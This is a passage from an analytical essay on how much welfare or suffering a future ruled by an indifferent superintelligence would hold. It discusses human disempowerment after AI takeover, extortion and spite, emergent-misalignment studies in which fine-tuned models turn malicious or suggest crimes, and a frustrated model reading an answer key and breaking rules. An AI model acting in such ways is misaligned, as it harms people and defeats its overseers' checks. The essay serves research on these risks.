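*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) goes further than Greenblatt and treats survival with hardly any resources as the likely outcome if AI development continues on its present course. It puts the chance of extinction at about 20% and the chance that humanity keeps a significant part of the endowment at perhaps 2%. Most of the remaining probability goes to a future in which people live permanently on a very small share of it.

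The argument starts from why humans treat other species badly. Some species are hard to preserve, and others, like farmed animals, suffer because people extract something useful from them. A superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would not have the second reason to mistreat them. It would also have all the technology it could want, so keeping people alive would take only a little matter and computing power. If training on human writing left the AI with even as much concern for us as we would probably feel for a civilization of intelligent octopuses, it would let us live.

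The author also suggests that the first AIs able to develop technology without human help might be afraid to build superintelligence before they knew how to align it, and so might enforce a pause of decades. If so, the superintelligence that eventually took charge would probably share their values, including any slight concern for humans they got from training.

Critics in the comments doubted several of these steps. One saw no reason to expect early AIs to slow anything down. He also thought the balance was fragile, since an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and one that valued them slightly more would share real power. Another cited indigenous peoples and extinct species as evidence that minds trained on human data may not protect the weak. The author conceded that the argument depends on a minimal degree of alignment, and that low resource requirements help "only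 up to a point". A superintelligence reluctant enough to use resources on people could even let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

In the model's terms, this AI has either a constraint or a concern that is soon satisfied. Such an AI is plausible, but 80% seems high for a view that requires it to care enough to spare us but not enough to do more. Like a preserved Earth, the sliver would be far too small to change the overall balance of welfare.

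### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could tell these kinds of mind apart by giving a model budgets ranging from a thousand dollars to a galaxy and measuring the share it devoted to welfare. A model with linear returns in everything and a stronger goal than welfare would give welfare nothing at any budget. A model with logarithmic returns, or a coalition, would give roughly the same share each time. If the model wanted only a fixed amount of welfare, the share would shrink as the budget grew. If it merely had a constraint, it would spend on welfare only when its plans were about to hurt someone.

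Mazeika and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves to language models' preferences. If those curves held at every scale, the models would belong in the bottom right cell of the table. But a curve that fits the quantities people usually write about may not hold for galaxies. A model might also offer 1% of any budget only because human donors talk in percentages.

Quick choices between two options may also mislead because they don't test whether a model would stick to a long plan. The commenter who raised the fruit example imagines a model that chooses somewhat at random, more often picking what it prefers. Asked once, it has some chance of sparing the Earth, but a long plan to do so would give it many chances to choose otherwise. If it had a 10% chance of choosing the Earth at each of ten independent decisions, it would stay with the plan only once in 10 billion attempts. Researchers would therefore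 have to test whether the model keeps spending resources on a slight concern throughout long projects that it believes are real.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that good behavior during training can answer the question. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. Giving an AI some human-like values is different from giving it all of ours at a low weight, to be satisfied once its other goals are sufficiently met. They expect its behavior to change when it can reshape the world and has far more options to compare. They are right that no test on a small budget can rule this out. Repeating the budget experiment as a model became more capable would at least show whether the share was holding steady or falling toward zero. Being sure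 would probably require a way to read a model's goals directly from its internal workings and some understanding of how those goals change when the model reflects on them.

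## What a small share would be spent on: survival, happiness or harm

The views also disagree about how an AI would use any small share of the endowment it set aside for others. Most arguments that an AI would be slightly kind, or that somebody would offer it something in return for kindness, concern the people alive when it takes over. Keeping those people alive produces far less welfare per unit of resources than creating minds designed to be happy.

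### Why a preserved Earth is not optimized value

An AI that spares the Earth does so on purpose, but nobody has arranged the planet to hold as much happiness as possible. People would still sleep, commute and worry about money, so e in the earlier formula should be close to 1 for their lives, about the same size as the average welfare of the AI's tools.

The break-even share is s·|w| / e. If tools use 1% of resources and |w| is 1, the share is one hundred-millionth for purpose-built minds with an e of a million, and 1% for ordinary lives with an e of 1. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the resources lost by preserving the Earth at under a billionth. If a full billionth supported ordinary lives, they would have one ten-millionth as much welfare as the tools. Purpose-built minds with the same resources would have a tenth as much.

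Delay would also waste most of that billionth, since the people themselves need only a planet. Their share of all welfare would shrink as the AI expanded, because its tools would multiply while the Earth stayed the same size.

Even an e of 1 may be too high for a planet. Eight billion people, each using about 100 watts of food energy, use energy equal to roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Much of the rest warms rock and water, and some feeds other animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are 10,000 times as many wild vertebrates as humans, and at least 100 million times as many insects and spiders. When they modeled a future that spread today's mix of life through space, total welfare was positive if they weighted animals by their number of neurons, and negative if they used the square root of that number. By the second measure, an AI that preserved the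 biosphere might be preserving more suffering than happiness. An AI that kept people in shelters or ran scans of their brains would avoid this problem, but it would still support only eight billion people.

Survivors could create optimized value themselves if they had enough resources and wanted to, but an AI could spare people without giving them any stars to use.

### Who would pay for dense happiness

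Those most likely to use resources to create purpose-built minds are impartial utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible and don't mind whose it is. We can't survey aliens or future people, so the evidence on how common this view would be among them comes from what people value today.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most people would prefer all humans and animals to be happy, other things being equal, and that far fewer have a general preference for suffering. As evidence, they point out that societies have rules that ban hurting some others but no rules that ban helping them. They admit this is hard to quantify. This evidence also shows only that people want existing beings to fare well, which someone can want without wanting trillions more beings to exist.

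Many common moral views give little support to creating happy beings. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, reports that on commonly held views, another miserable life is just as bad however many there already are, while each additional happy life adds less value than the last. Some philosophers go further and hold that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. People with these views might pay an AI to make its tools suffer less, but they would have little reason to pay it to create vast numbers of happy beings. The most common kind of altruistic buyer may therefore reduce the suffering an AI causes as a byproduct without adding any optimized value.

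How much power altruists will have is also uncertain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the essayist Brian Tomasik, who says that humane values have only mild control over the world today and that it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future. They also cite Shulman's reply that agents who want to create value would be at only a slight disadvantage in space against agents who care only about expanding.

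A few committed buyers could be enough to reach the break-even share. Suppose altruists of all kinds control 1% of resources, people who want dense happiness hold a thousandth of that, and they spend 1% of their holdings on it. They would then be spending one ten-millionth of all resources, which is 10 times the illustrative break-even share. At the brain-based ratio of 500, however, that is only a 200th of the break-even share. As with other trades, these buyers would usually do better to make the minds in their own territory.

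The AI might also want dense happiness, but in a distorted form. If its strongest goal were a flawed version of happiness with linear returns, it would put nearly the whole endowment into that version. Even if this delivered only a thousandth of the best achievable welfare (a q of 0.001), the total would be 100,000 times the byproducts in the earlier example. The flaw could also make q negative. DiGiovanni cites Bostrom for the possibility that an AI that cares about minds but misunderstands happiness would deliberately fill the universe with minds that suffer. At a q of -0.001, their suffering would be 100,000 times as large as the byproducts.

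### Threats, spite and proxies

Deliberate harm needs as few resources as deliberate happiness to outweigh the byproducts. If minds made to suffer had a million times as much suffering per unit of resources as tools have welfare, one hundred-millionth of the endowment would again be enough. Equal resources spent on happiness and suffering might not cancel out morally, because many people give suffering more weight the worse it gets.

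The main reason for optimism is that preferences opposed to ours should be rarer than preferences unrelated to ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine that, after reflection, we want a certain class of beings to be free. Future agents may well not care about those beings, but it would be a strange coincidence if they specifically wanted those beings to be unfree. This argument assumes that nothing in an AI's training or its dealings with others pushes it toward harm, an assumption that could fail in several ways.

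An agent that doesn't care about suffering could threaten to create it to get something from an agent that does. A lone ruler would have nobody to threaten, and an indifferent AI would not be moved by such a threat. The danger arises when indifferent and altruistic agents have to deal with each other, which is also when an altruist could trade for happy minds. Anyone who expects value to come from trade therefore has to accept some risk of extortion.

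Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect threats to use few resources because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. DiGiovanni agrees that both sides would want to avoid carrying out a threat, but thinks the familiar causes of war between rational parties could still apply to AIs. Threats could matter even if they were rarely carried out. If an AI threatened to use one part in 100,000 of the endowment for harm, and carried out one in a thousand such threats, the expected share spent on harm would be one hundred-millionth. Greenblatt mentions in his notes that an AI might use humans in a threat, or be paid to carry out someone else's. He thinks the result would probably be worse than death, but says it is unclear why anyone would bother with such a powerless group.

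Training might also select for spite. If only the gap between two agents' scores matters, an agent that gives up 1 point to take 3 from its rival gains 2 points on it. If training rewarded this often enough, an AI might come to value its rivals' losses for their own sake. DiGiovanni adds that an AI could learn vengefulness from human writing, since many people feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. An AI that wanted only to punish wrongdoers would run out of targets, but one that enjoyed others' losses might create new victims.

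Finally, because humans figured so heavily in its training, an AI could want something odd that involves them. For example, an AI that learned to value comforting people might want a steady supply of people in distress. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggests other odd wants, such as filling the Earth with rewarding work for a personal assistant, and asks why an AI that acts on small motives would act only on the good ones. Greenblatt replies that an AI could do something that destroys the Earth and still keep humans alive with few resources.

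He thinks active motives to kill or transform people are unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably endorse something less specific than a preference about the humans who happen to be alive. If such a proxy did shape the long-term future, he thinks the result could be somewhat worse than nothing, but "probably much less bad than optimized suffering". This seems right, because an AI that wants there to be distressed people it can comfort has no reason to make their distress as intense as possible.

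DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction, but they may still be important even if their probability is small. If there is a 1% chance that an AI spends a thousandth of its resources on bliss and a 0.1% chance that it spends the same share on agony, expected happiness is ten times expected suffering. Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight would regard the two as canceling out.

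### Near misses and wide misses

An AI with nearly the right values might be more dangerous in this respect than one with completely unrelated values, such as a paperclip maximizer. A single error could turn a goal of reducing suffering into a goal of increasing it, and a paperclip maximizer has no goal about suffering to reverse. DiGiovanni gives a low-stakes example of such a reversal from OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly. A bug reversed the goal, and the model learned to produce as many of those outputs as it could.

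MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, raises the possibility that safety research could make astronomical suffering more likely. If an AI with no interest in minds drove humanity extinct, the universe might contain very little suffering. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares AI development to throwing a dart at a board where the bullseye has a high score, some other areas have very negative scores, and missing the board scores zero. The negative areas represent AIs that want something vaguely like what their developers intended, while a miss represents an AI that wants, for example, paperclips.

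Byrnes thinks developers will give AI goals at least roughly like the ones they intend anyway, because everyone wants their AI to do what they intend and the obvious techniques are good enough to achieve that. If so, bringing those goals closer to what developers intend is an improvement. But he limits this claim to the kind of AI he considers most likely, and grants that some systems could develop hidden and nearly random goals during training, such as making everything in their field of view white.

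MichaelStJules doubts that bringing an AI's values closer to human values helps, even if no attempt misses them entirely, because such an AI may be more interested in creating minds of any kind, and others can threaten it with harm to the minds it cares about. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, points to *hyperexistential separation*, the idea that designers should keep an AI's goals well away from any that would make it pursue outcomes worse than extinction. Byrnes accepts that giving an AI the full range of human values creates risks from reversed goals and threats, and says that safety researchers might end up recommending against it.

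Whether better alignment techniques are worthwhile depends on which futures replace the ones controlled by indifferent AI. Suppose new techniques prevent indifference to welfare in 10 of every 100 cases, and 9 of those 10 lead to the best outcome while 1 leads to an outcome as bad as the best is good. The net gain is then worth 8 of the best outcomes. For someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight, the one bad outcome outweighs the 9 good ones. Nobody knows the actual ratio, and it could be worse for crude techniques that only just give an AI goals involving welfare than for later ones that improve on them.

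### Whether narrow training can make a model hostile

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) provides some evidence about how easily training can produce hostility by accident. Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They asked each copy 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Training on wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct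 ones did not. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward carries very little information, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training activates a character the model has already learned to represent. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

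In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such characters. They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with under 1% after training on good advice in the same fields. The researchers searched a million web pages for text that activated the internal features responsible, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

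These results weaken the counting argument as it applies to language models. Human writing contains many kind people and many villains but very few paperclip maximizers, so an AI that learned its character from human writing may be more likely to be hostile than one whose goals were drawn at random from all possible goals. The same fact supports the hope that it would keep some kindness.

However, the hostility is less consistent than it would be if the model had switched to an evil character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts. The more a prompt differed from the training data in the original model's internal representation, the less evil the answer tended to be after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning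 medical advice into code, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the misalignment varied across questions and was partly predictable beforehand.

Models trained on harmful data also differ in how they describe themselves. For *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of one model, each on a different harmful dataset, and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. Three versions chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. The other three always chose the aligned one, although when given ten attempts at each test question, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions.

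The effect can also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to eliminate it from the model trained on insecure code. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when the training included ordinary chat, only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Vetter and colleagues found that training directly on the villain stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had generated from those stories did.

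More worryingly, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment under realistic training conditions in 2025. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but the misalignment persisted when it carried out tasks by itself. An AI in control of the future would spend far more time on such tasks than on conversation. The researchers prevented the problem by first training the model on documents that broke the association between cheating on a task and being bad in general.

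Most of these tests score what a model writes, and a malicious answer takes no more effort than a kind one. Many of the answers also express something other than a wish for suffering. Wang and colleagues count advice to break the law as misaligned, and Vetter and colleagues found that most of the features that cause misalignment involve the pursuit of power and control. In one example, a model imagined a single people "all worshipping me". An AI like that might treat its subjects terribly, but minds designed for worship would probably suffer far less than minds designed for agony.

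## If byproducts are the whole balance: how large, and good or bad?

If an indifferent AI controls the cosmic endowment and nobody produces optimized value or disvalue in it, the balance is s·w, plus any welfare the AI itself has. Here s is the share of resources that runs sentient tools, and w is the average welfare of those tools.

### What the AI would still build

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, expects an indifferent AI to need robot workers, robot scientists, factories and supercomputers, whatever its final goal. Some of the minds involved might have bodies and jobs. Others might be *subprocesses*, small parts of a larger program. For example, a planning system could contain thousands of simple learners, each penalized for bad forecasts.

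The AI might also run simulations to find things out. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe an AI that puts simulated people in various situations to study their psychology and then destroys them. It could rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how likely it is to meet aliens. If the simulated animals could feel, they would experience hunger, disease and predation as real ones do. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, adds that an AI might use such simulations to predict what other agents will do.

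Even a tiny s could mean an enormous number of minds. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ of them, so a millionth of one star could support over a billion times as many minds as there are people alive today. The estimate assumes computers that nobody has built, but even if it is far too high, the number would still be huge.

Gloor argues that s also depends on what the AI wants. A paperclip maximizer gives up paperclips whenever it runs a simulation, so it runs only those that gain it more paperclips than they use up. But an AI that wants only to protect one paperclip, or to keep its own reward signal high, has almost nothing else to do with the endowment. It could devote whole galaxies to research that makes the paperclip or signal very slightly safer. Gloor therefore thinks people who want to prevent suffering should steer away from AIs with easily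 satisfied goals. This complicates Matolcsi's hope of a better bargain with such AIs, since the AI most willing to hand over power might also run the most tools if it refused. However, such an AI might run out of useful things to learn and leave most of its galaxies idle.

### Why the tools might suffer

Sotala and Gloor note that pain, or something like it, guides behavior in a wide variety of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. If it were also the most efficient way to control robots and software workers, an AI might build it into them. Humans might hesitate because they evolved to feel empathy for one another, but an AI that ruled alone would not need to get along with anyone. Gloor thinks that an AI with no specific preference against suffering would create minds that suffer if doing so helped its goals even slightly.

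The tools might also lack the pleasures that make up for pain in many human lives. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive emotions have broader effects. For example, joy makes an animal play, and play builds strength, skills and friendships that may be useful later. An AI that met all its workers' needs and wanted to keep them under control might have little use for workers that built up their own resources, so it might give them fear without joy. This is quite speculative, and an AI that needed inventive workers might want them to be playful.

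The amount of suffering depends heavily on how simple a process can be and still suffer. If any program that detects errors and tries to avoid them suffers a little, almost all of the AI's machinery might suffer. But very few of its tools might suffer if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed. Sotala and Gloor call this a central and unresolved problem.

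### Why the tools might feel nothing

Evolution could only modify existing animals, and only using living cells. Since it produced pain, pain must be fairly easy to reach in this way, but an engineer who can compare any number of designs may find something better. Gloor says only that evolution "weakly suggests" that some of the easiest minds to build can suffer, and he accepts that an AI might build all its machinery without the capacity to suffer.

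Efficiency can also remove suffering. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, which Sotala and Gloor discuss, argues that people are "not evil, just lazy". People keep animals in factory farms because this is the most efficient way to produce meat, and they would stop if growing meat from cells became more efficient. An indifferent AI would likewise abandon a painful design once it found a more efficient one, but the more efficient design could also be the painful one. Bostrom points out that anxious minds might be more productive than happy ones, and Sotala and Gloor note that Hanson's picture of hard-working, mostly happy digital minds depends on happiness and productivity coinciding.

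If no tool felt anything, w would be zero on theories that tie welfare to experience, and the AI's future would have the same value as an empty universe. Feeling is harder to avoid in detailed simulations. A crude statistical model could predict the size of a deer herd without any simulated deer feeling hungry. But a model detailed enough to predict what one frightened deer will do next might have to reproduce whatever makes a real deer afraid.

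Even if there is a 90% chance that the tools would feel nothing, the expected suffering or happiness would be a tenth of what it would be if they were certain to have feelings, and that could still be astronomical.

### Signs of distress in today's models

Researchers have recently begun to look for something like distress in language models. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) study *functional welfare*, which they define as welfare-like behavior that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals. A model could have functional welfare without feeling anything. When they repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model showed more frustration and broke more rules, for example by reading an answer key 38 percentage points more often.

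Jhaveri and colleagues also survey other experiments. In one, researchers found a pain-related pattern of internal activity in 25 models that responded to harm aimed at the model. When they strengthened the pattern artificially, models that had made harmful choices at most 4% of the time began making them 25–75% of the time, even when these choices gained them nothing. When the situation alone activated the pattern, the models never chose the harmful option. In another study, a small amount of further training removed Gemma's frustration.

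The pain pattern was about as distinct in models with 2 billion parameters as in models with 72 billion. If the pattern were related to suffering, suffering would not require a very large mind, and an AI's tools could contain a great deal of it. A simpler explanation is that even small models learn what pain is from human writing.

A model may also avoid something only because the words describing it are gloomy. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They had each model write about two "zones" with meaningless names. They then had it reprocess the text while they added a positive or negative pattern to its internal activity, only for the passages about one zone. After turning the pattern off, they asked the model which zone it preferred. Although the text did not change, five of the seven models reliably leaned toward a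 zone with a positive pattern and away from one with a negative pattern.

In another test, Berg and Kaiser gave one model tools to adjust its own activity. The model regularly removed a negative pattern but did not tend to give itself a positive one, which looks a little like an animal escaping from pain. But when the passages described another person's visit to the zones, the effect on the model's choice was about as large. So the models seem to have learned that a zone was bad, rather than that they had felt bad there. Berg and Kaiser say it remains unclear whether any experience is involved.

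Two other papers urge similar caution. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) traces how a model makes decisions about pain and pleasure, and warns that evidence about how a model works is different from evidence about experience. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. People can still take precautions despite this uncertainty. According to *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Anthropic gave two Claude models a way to end abusive conversations as part of its welfare research. An AI indifferent to welfare would have no reason to take such precautions for its tools.

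It is unclear how much of this applies to the tools of a far more capable AI. Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the models' states partly to human writing, in which people seldom respond to failure with indifference. An AI that designed its workers from scratch could leave out this influence, though a young AI might find it easier to use smaller copies of itself. Jhaveri and colleagues also think such states could be useful, because frustration signals to an agent that its approach isn't working. But Gemma did worse at its tasks when it was frustrated, so an AI would have a reason to remove the frustration.

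### Would the tools be happy or unhappy?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that the side effects of indifferent agents' actions are random and, on average, neither help nor harm powerless beings. They make an exception for creatures shaped by evolution, which may feel pain much more intensely than pleasure. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, offers an explanation he credits to Shulman, which is that an animal can lose all its future offspring at once, while the best single event gains it perhaps one chance of a pregnancy. An accurate simulation of evolution would reproduce this imbalance, but an AI that designed its tools from scratch could avoid it.

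Shulman expects minds built to feel pleasure or pain to produce either one equally efficiently, because their designers would maximize the feeling instead of using it to control behavior. His argument doesn't settle the matter for tools, since controlling their behavior would be the only reason to give them feelings. A reader of Shulman's post objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain should be easier to produce than pleasure. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage because this was useful, and that artificial minds need not copy the link. But an AI might also find it useful to link bad feelings to failure in its tools.

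An AI would find it difficult to control its tools with pleasure alone. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* explains that it is simpler to make fire painful than to make everything except fire more pleasant. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert, who imagines a robot that enjoys looking after its injured leg. Such a robot might injure itself on purpose to enjoy the treatment. A designer could instead raise every feeling by the same amount, so that even the worst was mildly pleasant. But if the injured robot still screamed and begged for help, it is doubtful that the designer would have removed its pain.

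People don't always learn better from punishment than from reward, though. In early experiments with two possible answers, people learned faster from being told they were wrong than from being told they were right. One explanation is that when there are only two answers, being told "wrong" also reveals the correct one. A study with four possible answers found no difference.

The balance may depend on what level of performance the AI treats as neutral. Reducing Suffering cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that bodies limit emotions because emotions use energy. Suppose an AI also limits its tools' feelings to save resources, and that a feeling twice as strong takes twice the resources. The AI should then treat a tool's median performance as neutral, because this minimizes the average strength of the tool's feelings. If a mining robot is equally likely to produce 8, 10 or 11 tonnes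 a day, its feelings are −2, 0 and +1, which average −1/3. If it is equally likely to produce 9, 10 or 12 tonnes, they are −1, 0 and +2, which average +1/3.

On this model, tools suffer on balance if their failures are larger than their successes, and fare well if the reverse is true. Maintenance robots might suffer on balance, since their work usually goes as planned but occasionally goes very wrong, while research programs that fail slightly every day and sometimes make a great discovery might fare well. If the resources a feeling requires rise with the square of its strength, the AI should treat average performance as neutral, and the feelings cancel out exactly. Zero net welfare is therefore a reasonable starting guess for designed minds, but it depends on untested assumptions.

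### Farmed chickens and designed minds

A commenter on Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article thought that the side effects of indifference should be bad on average, citing farmed chickens. People confine chickens, breed them in ways that cause chronic pain, and sometimes boil them alive. The commenter expected that red junglefowl, the chickens' wild relatives, have better lives. If optimizing for productivity usually makes animals worse off, it might do the same to digital minds. People might create these minds through a long and demanding search, then reuse them with minor changes in much harsher conditions than the ones that shaped them.

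Brauner and Grosse-Holz answered that a tool's life could be worse than its design allowed for and still be good overall, since the relevant comparison is between creating and using the tool and never creating it. The commenter replied that it was just as reasonable to assume the tool would have zero welfare in the conditions it was designed for, so that harsher conditions would make its welfare negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agreed that these were good points and that their own argument was speculative.

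The analogy with chickens fails in two important ways. A farmer sells a chicken's meat or eggs, so its misery matters to him only if it reduces the amount he can sell. But an AI would use many of its tools for their thinking, and a distressed mind may think badly, as Gemma's results suggest. An AI could also redesign both the mind and the job, whereas a farmer can breed chickens to grow faster but can't easily redesign a mind that evolved in the jungle to suit a cage.

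Redesigning a mind would also be more worthwhile for an AI that planned to make many copies. Suppose redesigning a mind takes a million times as many resources as running one copy, and the new design saves 1% of the resources each copy uses. The AI breaks even after 100 million copies, a tiny number for a civilization that spans galaxies. So the kind of poor conditions that persist on farms because fixing them isn't profitable might not last long under an AI.

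This helps the tools only where suffering reduces their output. If suffering makes no difference, the AI has no reason to remove it, and if it increases output, the AI has a reason to add more. The analogy to farmed chickens also fits simulations much better. An AI that wants to know how a frightened person behaves can't calm the simulated person without spoiling the experiment, just as farmers can't give chickens more room without using more land. The chicken example makes it reasonable to expect somewhat negative welfare among simulated animals and an AI's early tools, but it provides little evidence about workers that an advanced AI designs from scratch.

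### Comparison with an empty universe

Whether these byproducts are better or worse than nothing depends on one's moral view as well as on the facts. Suppose that in one future the tools feel nothing. In a second, they are mostly content, with 3 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. In a third, they are mostly distressed, and the ratio is reversed. An empty universe scores zero on every view.

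| Moral view | Tools feel nothing | Mostly content tools | Mostly distressed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Happiness and suffering count equally** | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| **Suffering counts ten times as much** | 0 | −7 | −29 |
| **Only suffering counts** | 0 | −1 | −3 |

Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally, and thinks the second and third futures equally likely, should regard the AI's future as no better or worse on average than an empty universe. But if the second is even slightly more or less likely than the third, the expected gain or loss is enormous because the endowment is so large. On the other two views, the AI's future is never better than an empty universe, and is equally good only if the AI's tools feel nothing.

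Someone with an intermediate view, who gives suffering twice as much weight as happiness, would score the second future at +1 and the third at −5. The second would then have to be more than five times as likely as the third for the AI's future to be better, on average, than an empty universe. At a weight of 3, even a future of mostly content tools would be no better than an empty universe.

Tomasik defends a view close to the bottom row. He thinks a mind could in principle feel pleasure as strong as the worst pain, but that preventing the pain would still be more urgent. He imagines a button that creates one person in torture and two in equally intense bliss. He would not press it, and suspects at least half of people would agree with him. Ord objects to this kind of view because he thinks we should use people's own scale of how good or bad their experiences are. Tomasik answers that a person's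 scale changes with the experience. A person under torture might give up any amount of future pleasure to make it stop, and a person in extreme bliss might accept any amount of future pain to make it continue. Tomasik sees no neutral way to decide between them, and sides with the person under torture.

Others doubt that there is any positive happiness to weigh against suffering. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes a view on which we mainly act to satisfy bothersome needs, so no state is better than perfect contentment. On this view, contented tools would be no better than no tools. People who think that creating happy beings is neutral would also see no benefit in creating such tools, even if their happiness were real.

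Sotala and Gloor distinguish a *net suffering outcome*, in which more beings have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones, from an *astronomical suffering outcome*, in which severe suffering is limited to a minority but still far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. A future in which most tools were content could easily be an astronomical suffering outcome without being a net suffering one. Classical utilitarians might accept such a future for its happiness, though they would much prefer one designed to be happy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think human values would be better than an AI's arbitrary ones according to nearly all moral views.

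### Making failure less harmful

In the earlier example, an AI spends a thousandth of its resources on happy minds, which have 100,000 times as much welfare as its tools. If the tools suffered, halving their suffering would improve the total by only one part in 200,000. If the AI created no happy minds, halving the tools' suffering would halve everything bad about its future.

Gloor's proposal is therefore more important if the dilution argument fails. He recommends *fail-safe* measures, which would make an AI cause less suffering if its developers lost control of it. He thinks this may be easier than getting everything right, because it means avoiding the worst outcomes rather than achieving a very specific one. The proposal also has wide appeal, since hardly anyone wants an AI to create vast amounts of suffering.

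One such measure is a *backup goal*, a simpler and less ambitious goal that would take over if the main one failed certain safety tests. Another is a *dummy goal* for early experiments. It would be easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to measure progress, but fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent. Gloor also suggests focusing safety work on the kinds of AI whose failure would cause the most suffering. He mentions reinforcement learning, because a system that seized control of its own reward could easily satisfy its goals and would have a great deal of room for simulations.

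The backup goal would have to be chosen carefully. Sotala and Gloor warn that if it were to reduce suffering, other AIs could manipulate the AI by threatening to create suffering. Gloor also admits that developers who take no precautions would be hard to persuade to add a backup goal. Developers now train goals into models instead of writing them down, so a team that failed to instill the main goal might fail with the backup too.

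Still, a fail-safe has to achieve much less than a goal of creating happy minds. If two worker designs perform equally well and only one of them suffers, an AI that cares slightly about welfare will choose the painless design, even if it cares far too little to give up a single star for happy minds.

This only works if the AI can tell which designs suffer and is averse to suffering itself. Otherwise, developers might train an AI to avoid workers that complain, and it might build workers that suffer without complaining. Sotala and Gloor recommend research into the biological and algorithmic basis of suffering, which could help with both conditions.
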